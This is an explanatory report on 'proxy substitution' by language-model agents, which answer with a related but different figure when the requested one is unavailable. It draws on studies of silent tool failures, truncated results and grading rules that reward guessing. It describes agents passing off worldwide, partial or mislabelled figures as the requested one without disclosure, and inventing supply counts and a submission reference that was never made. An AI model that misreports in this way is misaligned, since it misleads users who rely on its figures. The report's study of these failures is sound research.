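# Proxy substitution by language-model agents when a requested figure is unavailable

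## What proxy substitution is

A language-model agent is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks by letting a language model call tools, such as search engines, databases and calculators. *Proxy substitution* occurs when a user asks for a specific figure that none of the agent's tools can supply, and the agent answers with a related figure, or something calculated from one, instead. Agents can also do this with facts that are not numbers. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the tool for reading applications in a simulated campus financial-aid portal, and two models queried a different tool and reported on the application as if they had read it.

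In 2002, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described something similar in people, which they called *attribute substitution*. A person faced with a hard question answers an easier, related one, often without noticing the switch. For example, someone estimating what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may in effect report how easily examples of break-ups come to mind. This is only an analogy, because experiments on people are not evidence of why a language model reports the wrong figure.

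### How an agent gets its numbers

A language model cannot look anything up on its own. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes an arrangement in which the model writes a structured request, ordinary code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to read. That code is called the *harness*.

For example, a user might ask what Harlow Foods, an invented company, spent on research in Germany in 2025, in euros. The harness sends the model this question with a description of each available tool and its inputs. The model might reply with a request to call a tool named "company accounts" with the inputs "Harlow Foods", "research spending" and "2025". The harness runs the query and adds the result, say the number 48 million, to the conversation. The model then either requests another call or writes its answer,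 which ends the loop.

As Anthropic stresses, the model sees a tool's description and the data it returns, but not its code. If neither shows that 48 million is a worldwide total, the model can judge only from its training and the number itself. The bare agent loop also doesn't check the answer against the question, so it stops in the same way whether or not a result contained what the user wanted.

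A tool can also return a response that carries a success status but does not answer the agent's request. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) call this a *silent failure* in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. (An API is the interface through which one program queries another.) In their example, an agent queries a catalogue for the number of samples that meet two conditions. The documentation gets the name of one filter slightly wrong, so the catalogue ignores that filter and returns a count of the samples that meet the other condition. The agent then has the wrong quantity, although it did not choose to substitute it.

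### The five parts of a quantity

Whether 48 million answers the question depends on what it is 48 million *of*. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, a benchmark for agents that read company filings, pin down every figure by its entity, concept, period, unit and scope. The *requested quantity* is the figure the user asked for, with all five as the user meant them. A *proxy* is a different quantity, related to the requested one, that the tools can supply. It may differ in a single part:

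| Part | What it settles | In the Harlow question | A proxy that differs here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | whose figure it is | Harlow Foods | a rival's research spending in Germany in 2025 |
| Concept | the thing measured | research spending | Harlow's spending on new equipment in Germany in 2025 |
| Period | the date or stretch of time | the year 2025 | Harlow's research spending in Germany in 2024 |
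| Unit | what the digits count | euros | the same spending in US dollars, with the digits left unconverted |
| Scope | how much the figure takes in | Germany only | Harlow's research spending worldwide in 2025 |

Most of this scheme comes from financial reporting. Companies tag the numbers in their electronic reports using a standard called XBRL, and XBRL International's *Open Information Model 1.0* (2021) lists the "dimensions" that together identify a reported fact. Every fact must have a concept, and the other core dimensions for numbers are entity, period and unit. A period may be a single instant, which the standard treats as an interval of zero length, so a debt can be dated 31 December. Each reporting scheme can also define its own dimensions for finer distinctions. Zhu and colleagues added scope as a fifth part for all their figures, because a shareholding may belong to one firm or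 to the group it files with, and a balance of deferred pay may belong to one executive, one plan or the whole company.

The parts overlap a little. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, one agent reported 256 shares, the holding of a single firm, as the holding of a group, and they count that as wrong on both entity and scope. How such a case is classified matters little, since a figure that is wrong on any part is not the one requested. The scheme also applies outside finance. In the sample catalogue, the dropped filter changes the scope of the count from samples that meet both conditions to samples that meet one.

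People seldom spell out all five parts when they ask. A user who asks for "Harlow's research spending for 2025" may not have considered that the company's financial year could end in June. In one of the tasks that Liu and colleagues set, a request for World Bank data left out the year, although the environment held records for several years. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered for 2020 without mentioning the choice, when the sensible reply was to ask which year the user wanted. This is closely related to proxy substitution but arguably not an example of it, because until the user specifies a year, there is no single requested quantity for the 2020 figure to replace.

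### What an agent can do when the figure is missing

Suppose Harlow publishes only a worldwide total for research in 2025, 48 million euros, and the agent cannot get the German figure with any of its tools. The agent can then do any of the following.

- Abstain: "Harlow does not break down its research spending by country, so I cannot determine the German figure."
- Ask: "I can find only a worldwide total. Would that help, or do you have the German subsidiary's accounts?"
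- Give a disclosed proxy: "I could not find a figure for Germany. Worldwide, Harlow spent €48 million on research in 2025."
- Give an undisclosed proxy: "Harlow spent €48 million on research in Germany in 2025."
- Answer from memory: "Harlow spent €11 million on research in Germany in 2025", where the number comes from text the model saw in training.
- Invent a figure: "Harlow spent €17.3 million on research in Germany in 2025", where the number comes from nowhere in particular.

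In this report, *abstention* means withholding a number, either by saying that the figure cannot be determined or by asking the user how to proceed. Liu and colleagues likewise say that an agent abstains when it ends with an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, but not when it stops silently or proceeds while hedging. An agent that always abstains gives no wrong figures but is useless, so the error rate needs to be read alongside *coverage*, the share of questions a system answers instead of abstaining. Dip and colleagues report both measures for this reason.

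A *disclosed proxy* is one that the agent identifies as a proxy, so the user learns that the requested figure was not found. An *undisclosed proxy* is one that the agent presents as the requested figure. The number may be the same in both cases, as in the sample answers above, but a user who knows that €48 million is a worldwide total can decide whether it suits their purpose.

An estimate can also be a disclosed or an undisclosed proxy. If the agent also finds that 30 per cent of Harlow's research staff work in Germany, it can multiply €48 million by 0.3 to get €14.4 million. Reporting this as "about €14.4 million, if spending follows staff numbers" discloses the proxy and may be the most useful reply. If the agent instead reports it as Harlow's German research spending, the proxy is undisclosed, and the multiplication has made it look more like the requested figure.

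Whether an agent discloses a substitution seems to depend partly on the model. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. When a user's requirements could not all be met, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative, whereas Qwen models and especially Google's more often changed or broke a requirement without making that clear. The tasks involved advice and planning rather than searches for a missing number, so the result shows only that models differ in how openly they depart from a request.

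A model may also disclose a problem but proceed despite it. In another task from Liu and colleagues, a model correctly told the user that the word-counting tool it needed was missing, then continued with the later steps.

### Errors that look similar

Proxy substitution can occur even when an agent's arithmetic is correct. In an arithmetic error, the agent starts from the right inputs but miscalculates. For example, if Harlow had published its German spending as €10 million for a laboratory in Berlin and €4 million for one in Munich, an agent that added them to get €15 million would have made an arithmetic error, not substituted a proxy.

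Choosing the wrong source is harder to distinguish from proxy substitution. The test is whether the agent's tools could have supplied the requested figure. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) gives a clear example of choosing the wrong source, using 158 problems for PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. The agents could retrieve the program's own report, but three GPT models often left it unopened, answered from an output file they had designed themselves, and cut digits off the value. The paper calls this "evidence substitution", and telling the models which output was authoritative removed the problem. That fix is unavailable in proxy substitution, because no source the agent can reach contains the requested figure.

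The last related behaviour is invention. An *invented figure* is neither taken nor derived from any tool output. (Some studies call this "fabrication", but they also use that word for much else.) Liu and colleagues describe a disaster-relief task in which the instructions required the agent to check available supplies, but the tool for doing so was missing. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools, yet reported 1,200 bottles of water, 450 emergency medical kits and a reference number for a submission it had never made. Liu and colleagues rightly treat this as different in kind from substitution, because a proxy at least measures something.

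It is not rare for a language model to make up results when it loses its tools. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent that helps engineers tune a metal 3D-printing process by querying a predictive model. In one test, the agent's underlying language model kept its usual instructions but had no tools. In 80 per cent of runs, it produced either made-up predictions or unusable fragments of tool requests, and it never mentioned that it had no access to the predictive model. When it was given a neutral prompt and explicitly told to admit this, it did so in most answers, but most of those answers still contained estimates that a user could mistake for real output.

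A figure the model recalls from training counts as invented under the definition just given, because no tool returned it. Nobody reading the log of tool calls could distinguish it from a figure the model made up. The list of replies above keeps recalled figures separate because they may be true, or may have been true when the model was trained.

### Why an undisclosed proxy is hard to notice

Abstentions and disclosed proxies are easy to spot because the agent admits them in its answer. Detecting the other errors requires a *grounding check*, which is any test of whether the tool results support the answer. The most common kind is a *value check*, which tests whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. It detects both the agent's error in adding 10 and 4 to get 15 and the invented €17.3 million, which doesn't appear in the log and isn't the sum of any numbers there.

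An undisclosed proxy passes a check against its source. The €48 million is in Harlow's accounts, the agent copied it correctly, and a citation would lead a suspicious user to a real page that shows the number. Zhu and colleagues make the same point with the 256 shares, which pass a check that looks for the number in the filing because 256 appears there. Comparing the figure with a known correct answer would expose the mistake, but the user asked because they didn't have that answer.

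A *binding check* exposes proxy substitution by testing whether the number's entity, concept, period, unit and scope match those the answer claims. This is slower, partly because the necessary information may appear far from the number. For example, large investment managers in the United States report their holdings to the securities regulator on Form 13F. Zhu and colleagues explain that the form's values are in thousands of dollars if it was filed before 3 January 2023 and in dollars if it was filed later. A reader who sees 900 on the form needs the filing date to know whether it means $900 or $900,000.

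A binding check can miss a proxy because it compares the answer with the source but not with the question. Suppose a user asks how much Harlow spent on research in Germany, and the agent replies, "Harlow spent €48 million on research in 2025." The sentence is true, and all five parts are correct. The user will still take the amount for the German figure, and the proxy is undisclosed because nothing in the reply shows that the German figure was not found. Detecting it requires comparing the answer with the original question.

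## How tools reveal or hide that a figure is missing

Tool descriptions and results sometimes make it obvious to an agent that a figure is missing. Often they show no sign of the gap, and they may include a related number that would pass for an answer. The table shows six things that can happen when a user asks for Harlow's research spending in Germany.

| Form of absence | What the agent sees | What it could use as a substitute |
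|---|---|---|
| No suitable tool | a list of tools, none of which covers spending by country | the output of the closest tool, such as worldwide spending |
| Explicit error | a message such as "access denied" | nothing from that call, though other sources and the model's memory remain |
| Empty result | a success status and no rows | the number zero |
| Truncated result | the budgets of some German laboratories but not all | a total of the budgets it received |
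| Ignored filter | a success status and a figure for all countries | that figure, which looks complete |
| Nearest related passages | text about Harlow's worldwide research and its German sales | several real figures with the right words around them |

### Missing tools and explicit errors

When no tool covers a request, nothing fails. The agent has to notice from the descriptions that none of its tools offers what the user wants, and it can still call the closest one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, a study of how commercial APIs handle requests they do not understand, saw this with a service that lists cars for sale. Its documentation gave the options for a car's condition as "used or new". Asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used ones on all 23 attempts, and the service returned 21 plausible listings of the wrong kind. (It did accept a code for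 certified cars, but the documentation left that out.)

Clear labels may not prevent a model from substituting one value for another. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested three models on output from a research assistant for a historical archive, which numbers its documents and its page scans separately. The user wanted a scan number, but the output contained only a document number and a link, so the models should have said that the scan number was missing. When the document number was unlabelled, the models wrongly gave a scan number in all 120 answers. When it was labelled as a document number, they still did so in 113 of 120. The error has the same structure as substituting one quantity for another, because the models took a real identifier from the tool and presented it as a different one.

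It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is being honest when it says a tool can't provide something. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found that 336 of their 1,024 test questions asked for something the tool did not offer. The model that graded the answers sometimes mistook a truthful "this tool does not provide that" for a false excuse. A human annotator checked ten such verdicts and disagreed with all ten, so the researchers left these questions out of their main results.

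For the other 688 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool for a value such as an account balance, and the researchers made the tool return something unusable. When the response carried an error status, the model gave no dishonest answers under the study's standard prompt. When the status was "ok", up to 45.3 per cent of answers were dishonest. The rate was highest when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, but it probably overstates how often users would be misled, because Sethi and colleagues count repeating the placeholder as dishonest and few users would mistake it for a balance.

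An error message also gives the agent little it can use in later steps. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning with large collections of tools, agents never passed an error message to another tool as input, but after silent failures they reused the returned values in 42.2 per cent of cases. *When Tools Fail* (2026) reports that recovery rates were 37 per cent lower after silent failures than after explicit errors. A survey of common serving software in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found no model server or gateway that rewrites or annotates failed results, so the wording of an error message depends on the tool and the harness.

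### Empty results and ignored filters

An empty result may mean that no matching records exist or that the server did not recognise a term in the request. On one people-search service that Li and colleagues tested, a search for staff with the seniority "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people. The same search with "vice_president" returned a success status but no people.

The service handled a badly formatted range differently, by ignoring it. It expected "51,200" for company sizes from 51 to 200, and when the researchers wrote "51-200", it reported 160,884 people, exactly the number it gave with no limit on company size. An agent that received only this response would have a believable number that wrongly covered companies of every size. Dip and colleagues found at least one silent fault of this general kind in 11 of the 15 public research APIs they examined.

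Whether a bad request produces an error seems to depend on how the API's publisher has written its rules. Li and colleagues sent deliberately flawed requests to services from 27 vendors and excluded those that the server interpreted correctly. Where the API's formal description stated the rule in a form that software can check, all 111 flawed requests produced an error. Where the rule appeared only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 failed without an error. The researchers reached the vendors through a gateway run by a company called Monid, and the gateway raised 110 of those 111 errors. The researchers have ties to Monid, and their result mainly shows what a gateway can check, but software in general cannot enforce a rule it cannot read. In a wider audit of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions, they found a machine-checkable rule for only 15.2 per cent.

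### Truncated results

A truncated result contains real but incomplete data. Jeffries studied an archive assistant whose search tool fetched at most 20 documents. For the year 1920, the archive held 4,772 matches, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". Across eight cases of this kind, the models made a false claim about the whole archive in 62 per cent of their answers. They made no such claims when the output included the true total and a note that the list was incomplete. Some of the improved outputs also included instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the added facts.

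Tools often receive a warning that results are incomplete but don't pass it on to the agent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, surveyed the code of lookup tools, including many built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Among the MCP and toolkit tools that limit the number of results, about two in five (85 tools) gave no sign that more records existed. In 73 of those, the underlying API had supplied such a sign, but the tool's wrapper code discarded it. MCP has no field for marking the result of a tool call as partial.

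More capable models respond better when a tool indicates that results are missing, but they do not seem to notice the gap otherwise. Zhao and colleagues gave agents tasks such as cancelling a named person's reservation, when two reservations matched but the search showed only one. If the search also reported that there were two matches, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol looked up the second reservation every time and never cancelled the first. If nothing indicated a second match, they acted on the one shown in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. These tests concern actions rather than reported figures, but an agent adding up a list of rows also needs to know whether any are missing.

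An agent may not request further results even when it knows they exist. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined session logs from one piece of MCP software and found no agent that asked for the second part of a truncated response. They had not confirmed this on other systems, and the newest models' behaviour in the reservation tests suggests that not all agents behave this way.

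The harness can truncate results too. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studies an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The agent's harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length before the model saw them, although the model had plenty of room for more text. Whether a field survived depended on its position, so among the cut results one field reached the model in 99.3 per cent of calls and another in only 4.7 per cent. Two of the seven agent frameworks surveyed in the paper cut results in a similar way.

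In a controlled test, the agent made 28 per cent more tool calls when the harness cut its results, but it still identified the faulty process in all 15 runs. Sehgal and colleagues attribute the correct answers to the process being busy enough to show up in other results. An agent cannot recover this way if the only evidence is in the part that was cut.

### Searches that return the nearest passages

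Many tools for searching text collections rank passages by how close they are in meaning to the query and return the top few, even if they are poor matches, so a search may never come back empty. An agent looking for Harlow's German research spending could receive one passage about worldwide research spending and another about sales in Germany. Unless the tool excludes weak matches, for example by setting a minimum score, the agent has to work out that neither passage contains the answer.

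Sethi and colleagues cite two relevant earlier benchmarks. RGB tests whether models decline to answer when the retrieved documents are irrelevant. In FaithEval, models gave answers for which the texts contained no evidence. Both concern the use of retrieved text in general, so they give little idea of how often models substitute a related figure for a missing one.

### Which failures lead to wrong answers

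Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compared nine kinds of tool failure by causing them deliberately. They set 30 tasks, each needing a minimum of two to seven tool calls, using real files, databases and a local web server. In each run, they made one call fail in one of the nine ways. Some faults, such as a timeout, cleared on half of all retries, while others, such as denied permission or truncated data, never cleared. Every task had an alternative route to the right answer.

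Four agents, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one. The table gives the combined results as percentages of runs.

| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Corrupted data | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
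| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Program ends with an error | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| File or record not found | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

Truncated data led to more wrong answers than any other fault for every agent. The true rate of wrong answers from truncation is probably higher than 38.3 per cent, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault was triggered it changed nothing, for example when the query had returned a single row. Agents that were denied permission almost always failed to reach the right answer, but they usually reported the problem or gave no result. The study counts both as honest failure.

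The model also mattered. DeepSeek-V4 gave wrong answers in 5.5 per cent of all runs, compared with 19 to 26 per cent for the other three models, but its rate rose to 27.2 per cent on truncated data. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their statistics support this only modestly, because fault type accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in wrong answers and the model for about 4 per cent, leaving most of it unexplained.

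Kaynar and colleagues call all these wrong answers "fabricated", which they define as asserting wrong or unsupported values, but many may not be invented figures. In one of their examples, an agent received half the rows, added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. The $32,000 is an undisclosed proxy, a correct total for too few rows. The study does not separate such cases from invention or ordinary mistakes, so its 17.3 per cent overall rate of wrong answers does not measure any one of them.

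The effect of truncation also depends on what is removed. When Sethi and colleagues cut off a response before the requested value, only 3.5 per cent of answers were dishonest. The value was plainly absent in those cases, whereas an agent can still add up the rows in a shortened list.

Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool call fail in each of 27 tasks, varying only what the call returned. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2 per cent of runs with partial data, 19.8 per cent with a valid but empty result and 16.0 per cent with an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4's error rate fell from 25 per cent with partial data to zero with a denial, while the smallest Llama model's fell only from 37 to 33 per cent.

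The share of correct answers rose from 42.0 per cent with partial data to 60.5 per cent with a denial, while the share of honest failures stayed between 22.8 and 24.7 per cent. When a denial left them with no data, agents seem to have looked for the alternative route and often found it. In proxy substitution no such route exists, and the experiment does not show whether the same agents would then abstain.

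### Accepting incomplete data without noticing

Kaynar and colleagues attribute their results to *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on it. The retry counts are evidence against another explanation, that agents retry a failing call over and over and make something up as they run out of steps. On faults that never cleared, agents gave wrong answers in 20.7 per cent of the 1,322 runs where they repeated a visibly failing call at most once, compared with 7.0 per cent of the 129 runs where they repeated it three or more times.

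The comparison between runs with few retries and runs with more is weaker than it looks, because truncated data produces no visible error. Runs with truncated data therefore fall into the group with few retries and raise its error rate. For denied permission and required logins alone, the rate of wrong answers stayed between 11 and 15 per cent however often the agent retried, which suggests that retrying itself does little to prevent wrong answers.

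A separate count better supports the idea that agents saw nothing wrong with the data. In 609 runs, the agent's chosen call returned truncated or corrupted data. The agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of those runs, and 27.8 per cent of the 554 ended in a wrong answer. Repeating the call would have returned equally faulty data, but the small number of retries is consistent with agents not noticing the fault.

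If agents give wrong answers because they fail to notice that a figure is missing, they should do worse when they have less opportunity to think. Kaynar and colleagues tested this by repeating the runs without step-by-step reasoning. Wrong answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent overall, and from 38 to 52 per cent on truncated data. The share of correct answers barely changed, so the additional wrong answers replaced honest failures. Reasoning apparently helped agents recognise that they did not have the answer.

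Telling agents to be honest helped only where they could see the problem. The researchers added a short prompt passage telling agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. Wrong answers fell from 15 to 6 per cent after denied permission and from 13 to 7 per cent when a login was required, but rose from 38 to 40 per cent on truncated data. A total computed from truncated data arguably doesn't break the instruction, since every number in it came from a tool. The researchers also tried a supervising model, but it often missed these cases because it intervened only after an error.

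### What agents tell users after an empty result

Empty results led to fewer wrong answers than partial data in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, but they can lead an agent to report that nothing exists. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve models and live commercial services. A model could make several calls before it answered, and it received the real response to each one. In 94 of 192 such loops, the last response had zero rows.

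In these cases, the services had relevant records, but under terms that the agents had no good way of knowing. The description of the field for a person's department gave "executive" as an example and left out at least 17 other accepted terms. The requested figure was technically available, but to the agent it looked the same as a missing one.

Agents tried a different term in 11 of the 94 loops but never found one that the service recognised. They mostly tried synonyms, for instance moving from "information security" to "security" and then "cybersecurity". One agent dropped the department filter and received a count of 42,619,384 people. It then tried another term, but reporting that number would have produced the same error as a server that ignores a filter.

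A separate model classified the final answers. In 41 per cent of the 94 loops, the agent wrongly told the user that there were no matching records, and in 28 per cent it did so without hedging. Some of these answers were just "0", which is the correct count for a label that the service doesn't use and therefore a proxy for the count the user wanted. In 12 per cent of loops, the agent invented a figure. One model did this eight times, once stating that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies after its search had returned nothing.

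Most responses did hedge, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that agents blindly report false negatives. Sethi and colleagues found only one hedged answer in 5,111. The two results are closer than they look, because Sethi and colleagues counted only answers that gave a value together with a warning, and an agent with zero rows may have no value to give. Hedging is also of limited use here because, as Li and colleagues point out, it leaves the problem to a user who has less information than the agent. A user who reads that a search found no lawyers, and that the data may be incomplete, still can't tell that the service did not recognise the search term.

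## The choice between abstaining, estimating and substituting

An agent that notices that a requested figure is unavailable can abstain, give a proxy and disclose it, or pass a proxy off as the requested figure. The best choice depends on how likely an answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes part of this choice with a simple scoring rule and argues that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing.

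### When a guess pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is at least 0 and less than 1. Let p be the chance that the grader counts the agent's answer as correct. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The right-hand side comes from putting both terms over 1 − t, which gives a numerator of p − pt − t + pt, or p − t. The denominator is always positive and abstaining scores zero, so answering has a higher average score than abstaining only when p is greater than t.

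Take an agent with p = 0.4. Under ordinary right-or-nothing grading, t is 0 and a wrong answer costs nothing, so a guess earns 0.4 points on average and beats abstaining. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the same guess averages 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2. The same researchers give the correct value of 3 in a later article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).)

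The chance that a grader marks an answer correct can differ from the chance that it is true, which matters greatly for proxies. If the grader knows Harlow's German research spending, an agent that reports the worldwide €48 million has almost no chance of a point, because the two figures match only if Harlow does all its research in Germany. But if the grader only checks that the number appears in Harlow's accounts, p is close to 1 and substituting has a better expected score than abstaining at almost any threshold. An invented €17.3 million would fail with both graders, so careless grading could reward proxy substitution even where it penalizes invention.

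### The argument that scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two stages of a model's development. In the first, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The researchers prove that the model can also serve as a test of whether a statement is valid, by counting the statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. When no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with the birthdays of obscure people, this test must often fail, and the model must then often generate errors too. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This part of the argument applies mostly to figures that a model recalls from memory, such as a company's spending in one country, which may also appear in only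 one document.

The second stage, *post-training*, is meant to turn the text predictor into a reliable assistant. The argument about this stage rests on a short proof that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-nothing grading. This grading gives 0 points to every abstention, such as "I don't know", and 1 point to at least one possible answer. Whatever the model believes about which answers are right, at least one has a chance above zero of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked used this kind of grading.

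Search tools do not remove the incentive to guess. When a search fails, as it does when an agent's tools lack a figure that the grader has, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof does not cover benchmarks that mark a question as unanswerable and give the point for saying so.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release, so the researchers expect the scoring to shape the models. Their *Nature* article illustrates the problem with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained much more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

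The article also reports an experiment with four models released in 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This check reduced errors but also removed some correct answers. All four models became less accurate as a result, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was deducted for each error.

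Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself. With the rule stated, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so always abstaining would have scored higher. A model that overestimates its own p can still answer too often even when it knows the threshold.

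### Replies to the argument

Training can make a language model more or less likely to say "I don't know", even though the model only computes the next piece of text. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues from that premise that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining, and that incentives can change the style of what it generates but not the need to generate something. That need doesn't rule out abstaining, because "I don't know" is also a piece of text. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that training can encourage abstaining. Its experiments trained models on questions with checkable answers and also rewarded them for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

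Another objection comes from the theory of computation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, also says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, but it says false answers are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are compatible, since abstaining does not require the model to have the correct answer.

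Another reply accepts that incentives matter but places them in training rather than in benchmarks. Developers often train a model against a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers and that reward models learn this preference, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. If so, changing the benchmarks would not solve the whole problem. Such raters would probably also favor an undisclosed proxy, since it is stated confidently and comes with a real source.

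It is still unclear how much of the guessing comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to both missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but do not separate the two empirically. The training experiment that rewarded "I don't know" shows that a new incentive can reduce guessing. This is good evidence that the remedy works, but weaker evidence that the old incentives caused the problem.

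The 2025 paper's definition of an error also has a limit that matters for proxies, because it covers only mistakes that are evident from the question and answer. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The definition excludes this case because the user's meaning appears in neither the question nor the answer. It does cover the €48 million given for Germany, since the user named the country, but it would not cover a calendar-year figure given to a user who wrote only "2025" and meant the financial year.

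### Adding a disclosed proxy

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are not the only possible outcomes. A disclosed proxy fits none of them well because it may help without answering the question. The following extension of their rule is this report's own illustration.

Let v be the value of a disclosed proxy to the user, on a scale where the requested figure is worth 1 and an abstention is worth 0. Disclosing the proxy is better than abstaining when v is above 0, and better than presenting the proxy as the requested figure when v is above (p − t)/(1 − t). When both conditions hold, disclosing the proxy is the best of the three options. The table uses p = 0.4 and v = 0.3.

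| Reply | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed proxy | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Disclosed proxy | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The undisclosed proxy has a higher expected score than the disclosed one only when the penalty for an error is less than one-sixth of a point. At one-sixth, the two are equal, because 0.4 − 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3. Above that, the agent should disclose.

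The value of v depends on what the user needs the number for. If they want to know whether Harlow could have spent €60 million on research in Germany, the worldwide total of €48 million shows that it could not, so v is close to 1. If they have to enter the exact German amount on a form, v is close to 0. The estimate of €14.4 million, based on the share of research staff in Germany, may be enough for someone who needs a rough figure. But it looks more like the requested figure than the worldwide total does, so labelling it clearly is more important.

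Right-or-nothing grading does not count v. A reply that begins "I could not find a figure for Germany" will usually score zero, even if the rest of it is useful. In the example, an agent that discloses the proxy gives up a 40 per cent chance of a point and gets no credit for the disclosure.

### Three standards for a good fallback

Researchers disagree about what an agent should do when it cannot get an answer in the intended way, and their benchmarks reward different behaviour. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu and colleagues include a category of tasks that no combination of the available tools can complete. They hold that the agent should recognise this while planning and abstain "rather than produce a best-effort approximation". Their instructions to the grading model treat it as a failure if the agent "uses alternative tools or workarounds to complete the task".

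*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that an agent should look for another way when it meets an obstacle. The researchers built 830 test questions and 4,450 functions from a collection of database queries. Agents can answer each question by at least two routes that share no functions. For example, one route might use a single function that lists the staff of the largest department, while another uses one function to find that department and a second to list its staff. The benchmark disables the first function the agent tries, and the agent scores only if it reaches the reference answer by another route. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had great difficulty doing so. When the researchers disabled every route, models differed markedly in whether they detected that no solution remained, and some kept trying until they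 ran out of turns.

*Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that answers geographical questions and can either abstain or substitute. By default, it abstains when a necessary tool or dataset is unavailable, partly to avoid resource-intensive work that is unlikely to succeed. For their evaluation, the researchers put it in "best effort" mode, in which it uses the closest defensible proxy and documents the substitution. They did this so that missing data would not be counted as a lack of analytical skill.

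In the main test of open-ended problems, three experts each wrote a plan for answering every question, and the researchers combined the plans into one reference. A language model graded the agent's work against it. The agent could depart from the reference if a geospatial expert would accept its approach as answering the question equally well. If the approach was worse, the grader gave full credit for a slight loss of usefulness, half credit for a significant loss and none for a fatal one. One departure the grader had to assess was a proxy substitution, using the population of a whole district in place of the population inside the flooded area.

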